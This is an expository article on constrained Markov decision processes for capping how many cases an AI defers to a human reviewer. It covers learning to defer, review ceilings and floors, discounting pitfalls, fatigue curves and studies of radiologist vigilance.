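# Constrained Markov decision processes for limiting human review workload

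## Deciding case by case whether a person should review

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which the goal is to maximize reward while keeping a running total, such as fuel used, money spent or staff time, within a limit. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to systems in which an AI decides some cases and passes others to a person, whose time and concentration are limited.

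For example, a hospital might receive a hundred chest X-rays, one after another, during a shift. For each scan, the system either chooses the label itself (pneumonia or no pneumonia) or sends the scan to a radiologist to decide. Sending a scan is called a deferral, and the radiologist's work on it is called a review. The radiologist has time for about 30 reviews per shift and comes back rested the next day. The hospital wants as many correct labels as possible, but the system must decide whether to defer each scan before the later ones arrive.

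### Learning to defer

Computer scientists call the choice between the AI and the person *learning to defer*. The name comes from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which built on an older idea called rejection learning, where a program may decline to answer but incurs a fixed penalty each time it does. That penalty doesn't depend on who takes the case, so Madras and colleagues replaced it with the loss from the person's own decision. Their example is a program that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. Rejection learning would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, patients are better off when the program answers despite its uncertainty. The two approaches are equivalent only when the person's loss is the same on every case.

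*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the best possible rule for deferring to a person when all errors are equally bad. The system has a classifier, which proposes a label, and a rejector, which decides whether to use it. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's best label for scan $x$ is correct, and $e(x)$ the probability that the radiologist's label is correct. The rejector should defer to the radiologist exactly when $q(x) \le e(x)$. For example, if the radiologist has a 95% chance of being right about a scan, the rejector should defer when the classifier has an 85% chance, but use the classifier's label when it has a 98% chance.

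That rule does not limit how many cases the person reviews. A radiologist who outperforms the AI on every scan in a shift of 100 would have to review them all. Researchers therefore add a requirement on coverage, the share of cases that the AI decides alone. If the radiologist reviews 30 of the 100 scans, coverage is 0.7. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) defines target coverage as a minimum that the user sets. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same requirement as a cap on the probability of deferral, citing the person's limited time.

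A cap on reviews does not require planning when the reviewer's accuracy is fixed and all the cases are available at once. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that, under these conditions, a budget of $k$ reviews reduces to ranking the cases by the expected saving from a review. This saving is the AI's chance of error times the cost of that error, minus the cost of the review and the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. The reviewer gets up to $k$ cases with the largest positive savings, so each additional review is expected to save no more than the one before it.

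The savings can depend on the type of error as well as the AI's uncertainty. Yu and colleagues test their method on a classifier that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. In their main scenario, a missed warm day counts as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. If the reviewer is perfect, a day the classifier labels safe merits review when the chance of error exceeds 1%, while a day it labels too warm merits review only when that chance exceeds 33%.

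Their proof requires that deferring a case changes the total cost by the same amount whichever other cases go to the reviewer. This holds only if the reviewer's accuracy never changes, which most of the field assumes. Madras and colleagues treat the human decision-maker as a fixed black box, and Mozannar, Lang and colleagues model the human as a fixed predictor. Under this assumption, the radiologist may read some kinds of scan better than others, but has the same chance of reading a given scan correctly whether it is the first of the day or the ninetieth. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) object in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that this contradicts what psychologists know about mental fatigue, and their system, FALCON, drops the assumption.

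### Why a limit on the total links the choices

The hospital's scans do not all arrive at once, but the system could still approximate the ranking with a threshold on expected saving, set so that 30% of scans pass. This fixes only the average number of reviews. If the scans are independent of one another, the number of reviews has a standard deviation of about 4.6, and roughly one shift in six brings 35 or more. A hospital does not need a CMDP if it cares only about the average and its radiologist never tires. If the radiologist stops at 30, the threshold is not enough, because the system must also take account of how many reviews remain.

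In an invented example, two scans are left in a shift and the radiologist, who is right 95% of the time on any scan, has time to review only one. The AI has an 85% chance of being right on the first scan, so the case-by-case rule would send it for review. The second scan is equally likely to be hard, in which case the AI is right 60% of the time, or easy, in which case it is right 98% of the time.

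If the system uses the review now, the expected number of correct labels is 0.95 for this scan plus 0.79 for the last one (the average of 0.60 and 0.98), or 1.74. If it labels this scan itself and saves the review in case the last one is hard, the expected number is 0.85 plus 0.965 (the average of 0.95 and 0.98), or 1.815. Waiting is therefore better, even though a review would make a correct label more likely for this scan.

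Even without a limit of 30 reviews, fatigue makes each review affect the value of later ones. Suppose each review lowers the radiologist's accuracy on every later one by 0.2 percentage points, and 40 more reviews will follow. An extra review now would reduce the expected number of correct labels later in the day by 0.08. The system should therefore leave the current scan to the AI if the radiologist's chance of labeling it correctly is only 0.05 higher than the AI's.

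The same difficulty arises when cases wait in a queue for review. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a platform that moderates posts with a limited number of reviewers in each period, so posts sent to human review must join a queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers questions and can pass the doubtful ones to a pool of experts. They define the cost of a deferral as the immediate cost of the expert's work plus the expected rise in all future costs from adding one more question to the queue. The best rule is to defer when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds this total. A queue shrinks as experts work through it, whereas the count of reviews in a shift only rises, but in both settings the cost of a deferral includes its effect on later cases.

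The choice to defer can also take into account later stages of the same case. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) addresses treatment decisions, where what happens to a patient now alters the choices available later. Its method compares the long-run value of letting the AI act now with that of letting the clinician act, minus a penalty for deferring.

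### The shift as a Markov decision process

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for choices that affect later choices. Its main computational tool is dynamic programming, which finds good decisions by working backwards from the end. According to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, several authors used the idea in the 1940s and early 1950s, and Richard Bellman then studied it systematically.

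An MDP has four ingredients. The *state* is everything about the present that matters for the future. In the formulation of Zhang and colleagues it is a pair $s_t = (x_t, \rho_t)$: the scan that has just arrived and the workload, meaning the number of reviews already done in the shift. The *action* $a_t$ is either to let the AI label the scan or to send it for review. The *transition* says how the next state arises. Here a new scan arrives whatever the system did with the last one, and the workload follows a simple rule:

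$$\rho_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \rho_t + 1 & \text{if the scan goes to review,} \\ \rho_t & \text{if the AI labels it,} \end{cases}$$

starting from $\rho_1 = 0$. The *reward* is 1 if the final label is correct and 0 if it is wrong, whoever supplied it.

"Markov" refers to a condition on the state: once it is known, the earlier history adds nothing to a forecast of what comes next. This is why the workload has to be in the state. Two identical scans call for different forecasts if one arrives after five reviews and the other after fifty, and a state that held only the scan would hide the difference. (A radiologist who recovers over a coffee break would need a richer state still, with the time since the last review in it. Zhang and colleagues leave recovery within a shift out of their model.)

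A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. It may send a certain kind of scan to review with probability 0.9 early in the shift and 0.2 once the workload is high. The quality of a policy from some point onwards is its *value function*, the expected sum of rewards from that point to the end of the shift:

$$V^{\pi}_t(x, \rho) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k \;\middle|\; x_t = x,\ \rho_t = \rho \right],$$

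where $T$ is the number of scans in the shift, here 100. The subscript $t$ is there because a workload of 29 means one thing with two scans to go and another with sixty. A close relative, the action-value function $Q^{\pi}_t(x, \rho, a)$, is the expected sum if the system takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Many textbooks also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1. In a hospital shift there is little reason to, since a correct label at four in the afternoon is worth as much as one at nine in the morning.

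The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies an equation that ties each moment to the next:

$$V^*_t(x, \rho) = \max_{a}\ \Big\{\, r(x, \rho, a) + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[ V^*_{t+1}(x', \rho') \big] \Big\}.$$

Here $r(x, \rho, a)$ is the chance of a correct label under action $a$, $x'$ is the next scan and $\rho'$ is the workload after the action. The case-by-case rule of learning to defer maximises only the first term and ignores the second, which accounts for the action's consequences for later scans.

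The two-scan example fits this equation if the system is not allowed to defer once the workload reaches 30. Before the last scan arrives, the expected value of the final step is 0.965 at a workload of 29 and 0.79 at a workload of 30. Saving the remaining review for the last scan therefore adds 0.175 expected correct labels, while using it on the current scan would add only 0.10.

### Limits on expected totals

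An ordinary MDP has a single quantity to maximise. To discourage reviews within it, the hospital could subtract a penalty from the reward each time, but somebody would have to say how many correct labels one review is worth, and few managers could answer. They can say that the radiologist has time for 30. A CMDP takes the requirement in that form. It adds to the MDP one or more *costs*, each a number $c_i(s, a)$ that accrues with every action, and a limit $d_i$ for each:

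$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_i(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, give essentially this definition with a single cost. They also point out that a gamble with an even chance of incurring some cost adds half of that cost to the expected total, whichever way it turns out. By the same arithmetic, a policy that produces 20 reviews in half of all shifts and 40 in the other half satisfies a limit of 30 expected reviews per shift.

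The survey *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Halev and Liu, separates cumulative constraints, which limit a total, from instantaneous ones, which every action must satisfy. A robot's energy supply is an example of the first kind, and the rule that a self-driving car must not cause an accident is an example of the second. A limit on reviews is cumulative. No single deferral breaks it, so the system cannot check it by looking at one decision.

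Researchers studied this problem before it had its current name. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) gave an algorithm for minimising a long-run average cost under side conditions on how often the process visits each state and takes each action. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) maximised an average reward under a cap on an average cost, with computer and communication networks in mind. Both papers deal with processes that run indefinitely. A reviewer's shift ends, so *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998), which adds costs up to a total, is closer to the review problem. Altman's work of the 1990s, which led to a book in 1999, gave the subject a unified theory. Kurečka and colleagues and Liu and colleagues cite this work for the definition.

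For the radiologist, each review counts as 1, and the expected total can be at most 30. A hospital may also want to set a minimum, because in a system like the one Saketos and colleagues study, only deferred cases ever receive a verified answer, and without them nobody would learn that the AI had begun to fail. The reviewer may also need a few cases to warm up. Zhang and colleagues assume that performance rises over the first reviews of a shift before it falls.

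## Writing a ceiling and a floor on reviews as cost constraints

Suppose another hospital has more radiologist time and wants between 55 and 65 of the 100 scans in each shift to go to review. To put this into a CMDP, the designer first gives every action a cost. Zhang and colleagues use the simplest one:

$$c(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the scan goes to review,} \\ 0 & \text{if the AI labels it.} \end{cases}$$

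The cost does not depend on the scan or on how tired the radiologist is. Added up over the shift, it is the number of reviews, which equals the workload $\rho$ after the last scan. The expected total under a policy $\pi$ is

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

and the hospital's requirement is $d_l \le J_c(\pi) \le d_u$, with a floor $d_l$ of 55 and a ceiling $d_u$ of 65.

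The general definition of a CMDP only has constraints of the form "at most". The ceiling already fits. For the floor, the designer multiplies both sides by −1, which reverses the inequality:

$$J_c(\pi) \ge d_l \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad -J_c(\pi) \le -d_l.$$

The floor becomes a second constraint, with a cost of −1 per review and a limit of −55. A policy that averages 60 reviews has a total cost of −60, which is below −55, so it complies.

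Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, get the same effect without negative costs. They train video game characters, and each cost is an indicator, equal to 1 when the character shows some behaviour and 0 otherwise. To require a behaviour, they put the cost of 1 on its absence. The hospital could likewise put a cost of 1 on each scan the AI labels alone, with a limit of 45. In a shift of 100 scans, this is equivalent to a floor of 55 reviews. In a shift of 80 scans it is weaker, because 45 unreviewed scans leave only 35 for the radiologist. Keeping costs at or above zero also has a theoretical advantage, because the results in Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, on how different kinds of constraint relate depend on that assumption.

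In a shift of 100 images, the ceiling of 65 reviews means coverage must be at least 0.35, and the floor of 55 means it can be at most 0.45. Zhang and colleagues set their limits as shares, 0.55 and 0.65, to get a coverage of about 0.4. Their simulated shifts have either 100 or 200 images, so these limits allow 55 to 65 reviews in the shorter shifts and 110 to 130 in the longer ones.

The two units are easy to mix up. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that a limit has to be on the same scale as the total it applies to. Zhang and colleagues write $J_c$ as a sum over the shift. Taken literally, a limit of 0.65 on that sum would allow less than one review per shift. Anyone who reuses their formula should therefore divide the sum by $T$ or multiply the limits by $T$.

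### Why late reviews should count in full

Reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error, usually applies a discount factor $\gamma$, so that an event $t$ steps from now counts only $\gamma^t$ as much. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts expected future cost in the same way as expected future reward. This gives the wrong answer for a limit on reviews, because later reviews count less than earlier ones.

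With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first review of the day counts as 1 and a review of the hundredth scan counts as 0.37. A radiologist who reviews every scan in the shift has a discounted total of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{99} 0.99^t = \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 63.4.$$

A ceiling of 65 on this total would not bind under any policy. A floor of 55 would require too many reviews. The hospital asked for 55 to 65, but the radiologist would need at least 80 to reach a discounted total of 55, even by reviewing the first 80 scans of the day.

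One repair is to convert the limits. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a formula for turning a permitted frequency into a discounted limit:

$$d = d_{\text{rate}} \cdot \frac{1 - \gamma^{N}}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $d_{\text{rate}}$ is the permitted share of costly steps and $N$ is the length of the episode. For a share of 0.65 and 100 scans, $d$ is about 41.2. The same source also gives a shortcut for long episodes, $d \approx d_{\text{rate}}/(1-\gamma)$, which drops the term $\gamma^N$. A hundred scans are too few for that. The shortcut yields 65, the ceiling that never binds.

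Even the full formula assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode. A discounted ceiling of 41.2 would allow only 52 reviews if they all came at the start of the shift, but 75 if they all came at the end. Discounting would therefore give the system an incentive, unrelated to accuracy or fatigue, to postpone reviews.

Leaving the cost undiscounted is simpler, and Zhang and colleagues set its discount factor to 1 so that the constraint matches the intended coverage. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, made the same choice for an AI assistant that can override a person's controls in a video game. They limited the number of overrides and saw no reason to allow more in a longer game. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, object to discounting more broadly.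 They regard the discount factor as an arbitrary way to keep infinite sums finite, with little meaning in engineering. A shift ends after 100 scans, so its sums are finite without discounting.

The error from discounting can grow with the length of the episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limit on a robot's total cost to derive a limit $\delta$ on the chance that it enters an unsafe state. This result is exact without discounting, but with discounting the chance can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$, where $T$ is the episode length. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 100$, $T(1-\gamma)$ equals 1, so the possible excess is of the same order as $\delta$ itself.

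A discount has one legitimate use here, which is to make training more numerically stable. Roy and colleagues use a discount below 1 in the learned estimates of future cost for this reason, but they check their limits against a plain average, in which every step has equal weight. Zhang and colleagues list a general discount factor of 0.99 among their training settings and use the same symbol in their algorithm's formula for future cost. Someone reimplementing the method would need to set the cost's discount to 1 separately.

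### Limits on the average and limits on every shift

$J_c$ is an expected value, so a limit on it is an *average limit*: it holds over many shifts taken together. A *hard limit* holds in every shift:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\, d_l \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t, a_t) \le d_u \,\right] = 1.$$

The difference is large even for a well-behaved policy. Suppose the system sends each scan to review with probability 0.6, independently of the others. It averages 60 reviews a shift, in the middle of the band, but the standard deviation is 4.9, and about 26% of shifts fall outside 55 to 65. In a year of 250 shifts, that is about 65 shifts, roughly half with too many reviews and half with too few.

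Zhang and colleagues first write their two limits on the sum itself, as if they had to hold in each shift, but then train the system on the expected sum, so their method enforces the limits only on average. This is the usual choice. Wachi and colleagues, who describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint, say the average limit is popular because the reward is also an expected sum, so the same mathematics handles both.

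A hospital could also set a constraint in between, such as allowing no more than 5% of shifts outside the band. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, mentions such *chance constraints* as one extension of the CMDP. The coin-flipping policy would leave far more than 5% of shifts outside the band.

Tightening the average limit until bad shifts become rare can be arbitrarily wasteful in the worst case, as McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, the coin-flipping policy would have to lower its review probability to about 0.5 to exceed 65 reviews in fewer than one shift per thousand. It would then average 50 reviews, which is below the floor.

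McMahan and Zhu study hard limits that must hold at every moment, not only at the end. For a ceiling on reviews, the two requirements are equivalent because the count never goes down. A floor of 55 reviews can't hold at every moment, since nobody can have done 55 reviews after ten scans. But it can be rewritten as a ceiling on the scans that the AI labels alone. If the day has 100 scans, that count must never pass 45, which the system can check at any point.

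A hard limit also requires the policy to know how much of the allowance is left. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, consider a cap on the number of damaging events in an episode and show that a policy based only on the current situation can miss the best solution. In their example, the best policy takes a rewarding but damaging action exactly as often as the cap allows and then stops. A policy without a memory of past damage cannot do this, so it has to avoid the action altogether. Zhang and colleagues' state already contains the workload, which is all the memory that a cap on reviews needs. (Later sections describe methods that enforce such a cap.)

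The kind of limit a hospital needs depends on why it has one. If it pays for radiologists from an annual budget, an average limit is fine, because a quiet Monday can offset a busy Tuesday. But an average limit doesn't work if the radiologist goes home at six, because time left over on Monday can't be used on Tuesday.

### What to count

Counting reviews treats a ten-second confirmation the same as a difficult twenty-minute case. If the hospital's scarce resource is time, the cost of a review can be its expected length in minutes. Georgiev and colleagues prefer costs in real units, such as time or energy, to parameters that a designer tunes until the behaviour looks right.

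Whether the limit is on reviews or minutes affects which scans the radiologist sees. Suppose a routine scan takes two minutes to review and a hard one takes ten, and review raises the chance of a correct label by 0.08 on the routine scan and 0.20 on the hard one. A limit on the number of reviews favors the hard scan, but a limit on minutes favors the routine scan, where the chance of a correct label rises by 0.04 per minute of review, compared with 0.02 on the hard scan. A hospital that switches from counting reviews to counting minutes may therefore leave more of the hard cases to the AI alone. That could be the right use of the radiologist's time, but the hospital should know about it before switching.

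Measuring cost in minutes also complicates the computation if the limit is hard. McMahan and Zhu show that a hard limit with varying costs contains the knapsack problem, in which one must choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit, and no known method solves every case of that problem quickly. Rounding to whole minutes keeps most practical cases manageable. In a 100-scan shift, the total can take only 101 values if every review has a cost of 1, and a few hundred if costs are in whole minutes. With minutes, the state would have to record the minutes used so far, since the number of reviews no longer determines them.

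A third option is to weight reviews by difficulty, for instance 1 for a routine scan and 3 for a hard one. This could track mental effort better than time does, but someone has to justify counting a hard scan as three routine ones. A plain count doesn't require that judgement, and anyone can check it against the hospital's records.

The expected total doesn't show how the reviews are spaced, whatever unit it uses. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, criticise expected totals for not distinguishing rare severe events from frequent mild ones, and propose measuring the longest unbroken run of costly steps in an episode. Sixty reviews in a row and sixty reviews with gaps between them have the same $J_c$, though the first schedule is probably harder on the radiologist. A designer who wants to guarantee breaks could add another cost,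 such as 1 for every review that directly follows five others, and give it its own limit.

The period over which the costs add up also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides cases into batches, such as one working day each, and limits how many cases each expert gets per batch, because balancing work over a month is different from balancing it daily. A monthly limit of 1,200 reviews over 20 shifts permits 60 a day, but also ten shifts of 100 followed by ten of 20. Similarly, under a single limit on a team's total, one radiologist could end up doing most of the work, so each radiologist needs a separate cost and a separate ceiling.

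### Limits that no policy can meet

The system can almost always satisfy a limit on the average number of reviews. By choosing a fixed probability of reviewing each scan, it can produce any expected total from 0 to 100, regardless of how hard the scans are or how good the AI is. A band is impossible only if its floor is above its ceiling or above the number of scans.

A ceiling or floor can be impossible to meet, sometimes because it conflicts with another rule. If the hospital requires a radiologist to read every child's scan, and 70 of the 100 scans are of children, no policy can keep to a ceiling of 65 reviews. A floor of 55 reviews is impossible on a day with 50 scans, although a floor of 55% is not. A hard limit can also fail because reviews come in whole numbers. No single shift of 100 scans can have between 55.1% and 55.9% of them reviewed, although an average can fall in that range.

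Very narrow bands cause a different problem. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) base their safety guarantees on the assumption that some policy keeps its expected cost below the limit by a positive margin. Setting both the floor and the ceiling to 60 leaves no margin, because any policy below the ceiling is also below the floor. A band from 55 to 65 avoids this.

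McMahan and Zhu's algorithm returns "Infeasible" when no policy fits the limits, but not all software reports this. A training method that raises the penalty for a review until the limit holds would keep raising it if the limit were impossible. Before training starts, it is therefore worth comparing the limits with the mandatory reviews and the smallest expected number of scans.

### A limit or a price

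A designer could do without limits and subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for every review. The problem is then an ordinary MDP:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, c(s_t, a_t) \big)\right].$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the radiologist never tires, a review is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a correct label by more than five percentage points.

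A hospital that knows how many reviews its radiologist can do, but not how many correct labels a review is worth, could adjust the penalty until the number of reviews comes out right, but the right penalty is hard to find. Ray and colleagues note that a designer cannot work it out from the desired behaviour, or check a proposed value, before running the training. Tan and colleagues add that the right value varies with the task and with the scale of the rewards. If the designer raises the reward for a correct label from 1 point to 10, the penalty must also grow tenfold, while a ceiling of 65 reviews can stay the same.

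Sometimes no fixed penalty per review reliably produces the desired number of reviews. Suppose a hospital wants 60 reviews in a shift with 50 hard scans, on which review raises the chance of a correct label by 0.25, and 50 easy ones, on which it raises it by 0.05. With a penalty below 0.05, the best policy reviews all 100 scans. Between 0.05 and 0.25 it reviews only the 50 hard ones, and above 0.25 it reviews none. At exactly 0.05, reviewing an easy scan is as good as not reviewing it, so a policy with 60 reviews is among the best, but it is tied with policies that make 50 or 100. Real scans vary more smoothly, which makes the jumps smaller. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty in general form, with an example of a constrained problem whose best policy cannot come from any fixed weighting of the rewards.

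Roy and colleagues tested how well a search over penalties works. Their character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalties for each requirement, ranging from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a policy for every combination. When the marker was the only requirement, all seven policies met it, and several also performed well on the main task. With the marker and lava requirements, two of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations gave a policy that met them all and performed well.

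The first of these results is closest to the hospital's situation, because the hospital has only one quantity to control. A few training runs with different penalties might well be enough to find one that gives about 60 reviews. The experiment is a stronger argument for constraints when there are several radiologists, each with their own limit, or additional rules about breaks. The lava result also suggests that finding the right penalty gets harder when a requirement interferes with the main task, as a tight ceiling on reviews would.

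A fixed penalty has a further problem when reviews have both a ceiling and a floor. A positive $\lambda$ discourages reviews, which helps with the ceiling, but the floor may require a negative $\lambda$, which rewards them. The designer would have to know beforehand which limit the system was going to hit. If the best policy would do 60 reviews with no penalty or reward, both limits are already satisfied and $\lambda$ should be zero. Ray and colleagues argue that, for safety requirements in general, reducing the cost beyond some threshold brings no useful benefit, and that a constraint can specify this threshold. Methods for solving CMDPs also use weights like $\lambda$, called multipliers, but they adjust them during training until the limits hold.

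A fixed penalty is enough when a review has a real price. If an outside service charges the hospital per scan and has no shortage of staff, and the hospital can put a value on a wrong label, then the hospital already knows $\lambda$. A ceiling would be worse in that case, because the hospital should buy more reviews on days with many hard scans and fewer on easy days.

### Fixing the accuracy and minimising the reviews

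The hospital could also turn the problem around and ask for the fewest reviews that keep accuracy above a set level:

$$\min_{\pi}\ J_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right] \ge d_r,$$

where $d_r$ might be 92 correct labels out of 100. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, use this form with the roles of human and machine exchanged. A person flies a simulated spacecraft or quadrotor, and an AI assistant adds corrections to the controls. The assistant learns to make its corrections as small as possible while keeping the expected return, which in their tests mainly reflects not crashing, above a threshold. They chose this because the assistant does not know where the pilot wants to go. Without the minimisation, it could avoid crashes by cancelling the pilot's commands and hovering in place.

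This version suits a hospital that must meet an accuracy standard and wants to free its radiologist for other work. The hospital needs to know what accuracy is achievable, and Tan and colleagues criticise Schaff and Walter's method on this point because choosing the target requires a thorough understanding of both the task and the user. An accuracy requirement is also more likely to be impossible to meet than a requirement on the number of reviews. A system can always send 60 of 100 scans for review, but if the AI and the radiologist both misread the same scans, no division of work between them will produce 99 correct labels.

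## How the number of reviews changes their quality

The hospital counts every review equally toward its range of 55 to 65 per shift, but a radiologist may not do the sixtieth as well as the first. A CMDP can account for this only if someone specifies how workload affects accuracy.

### A curve for warming up and tiring

The rule that Zhang and colleagues use is a function $w(\rho)$, the probability that the reviewer labels a case correctly at workload $\rho$. It rises briefly and then falls:

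$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\hat\rho L}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho \le \hat\rho L, \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{\,k(\rho - \bar\rho L)}} & \text{if } \rho > \hat\rho L. \end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the number of cases in the shift. The reviewer's accuracy starts at $w_0$ and rises, slowly and then faster, to a peak of $w_{\text{peak}}$ when the workload reaches a share $\hat\rho$ of $L$. It then falls along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve towards a lowest level $w_{\text{base}}$. The fall is half complete when the workload reaches a share $\bar\rho$ of $L$, and $k$ sets how abrupt it is.

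One of the example reviewers that Zhang and colleagues plot has $w_0 = 0.9$, $w_{\text{peak}} = 1$, $w_{\text{base}} = 0.7$, $k = 0.1$, $\hat\rho = 0.05$ and $\bar\rho = 0.375$. In a shift of 100 scans, this person peaks after five reviews and is halfway down the slope after 37.5:

| Workload | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 91.6% | 100% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 90.4% | 83.1% | 76.7% | 72.9% | 70.4% |

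This radiologist's accuracy averages about 95% over the first 30 reviews and about 80% over the next 30. After 55 reviews, another one is worthwhile only if the AI has less than a 74% chance of being right about the scan, and a shift may not contain enough such scans to fill the hospital's band. At its steepest, the accuracy curve drops by 0.75 percentage points per review, nearly four times the rate in the first section's invented example of fatigue.

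The simulation makes some strong simplifying assumptions: scans labeled by the AI do not tire the radiologist at all, accuracy is the same for every scan at a given workload, and a mistaken reviewer picks one of the wrong labels at random. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) points out that the effects of fatigue may depend on how difficult a case is. If tired radiologists still read obvious scans well and lose accuracy mostly on subtle ones, $w(\rho)$ understates the damage from fatigue, because a good system defers the subtle scans.

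The curve also mixes units, since the peak and the midpoint of the decline are shares of the shift's length, while $k$ is a rate per review. In a shift of 200 scans, the same reviewer would peak after ten reviews and reach the midpoint of the decline after 75, but having more scans waiting does not make a reviewer tire half as fast. A hospital using this curve should set both points as numbers of reviews, based on its own records.

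How far performance falls matters most. For slides of colon tissue, Zhang and colleagues choose peak performance at random between 0.9 and 1.0 and the lowest level between 0.6 and 0.7, so their simulated pathologists can lose 20 to 40 percentage points. For photographs sorted by emotion, the possible loss is 40 to 70 points. They say that the psychological literature can supply the parameters, and they cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. A single incident can't establish how performance changes with workload, and the larger studies of radiologists have found much smaller changes.

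### What happens to people who read many images

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace research on vigilance to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. The psychologist N. H. Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement and have studied it extensively, but nearly all of the evidence comes from experiments. Among 608 studies in the Medline database, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found four conducted in real working conditions.

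Some tests on radiologists gave similar results. *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997) used data from a national self-assessment scheme for British breast screening, in which radiologists read a standard set of films, and found that performance decreased after 70 or 80 minutes. *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) found that radiologists were worse at recognising normal images at some times of day. Mou and colleagues quote the group's figures for 197 radiologists at a workshop, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly judged healthy) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

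The largest study of the question in clinical practice found no such decline. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, normally in the same order. If their attention flags towards the end of a batch, both are likely to miss cancers in the same women. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) therefore set out a plan for a randomised trial in which one reader would read half of the batches in reverse order. The trial was to be large enough to show whether this led to one extra cancer being detected per 2,000 women.

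Having the two readers go through a batch in opposite orders made no real difference. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) report that readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and recalled 4.14% and 4.17% for further tests, respectively. But a batch has only 30 to 50 women, which takes 15 to 25 minutes at the usual pace of two women a minute, and Mackworth's observers were still doing well after that long.

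The 2024 analysis fills this gap, because many readers in the trial worked through several batches without stopping. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tracked 360 readers through up to 200 women after a break, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of cancers they detected did not change, but the share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% at the hundredth woman and 3.24% at the two-hundredth. Nearly all the recalls they avoided were false alarms. Readers also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55. The recall rate also fell in the batches read in reverse order, so it didn't fall because the later women were easier to assess.

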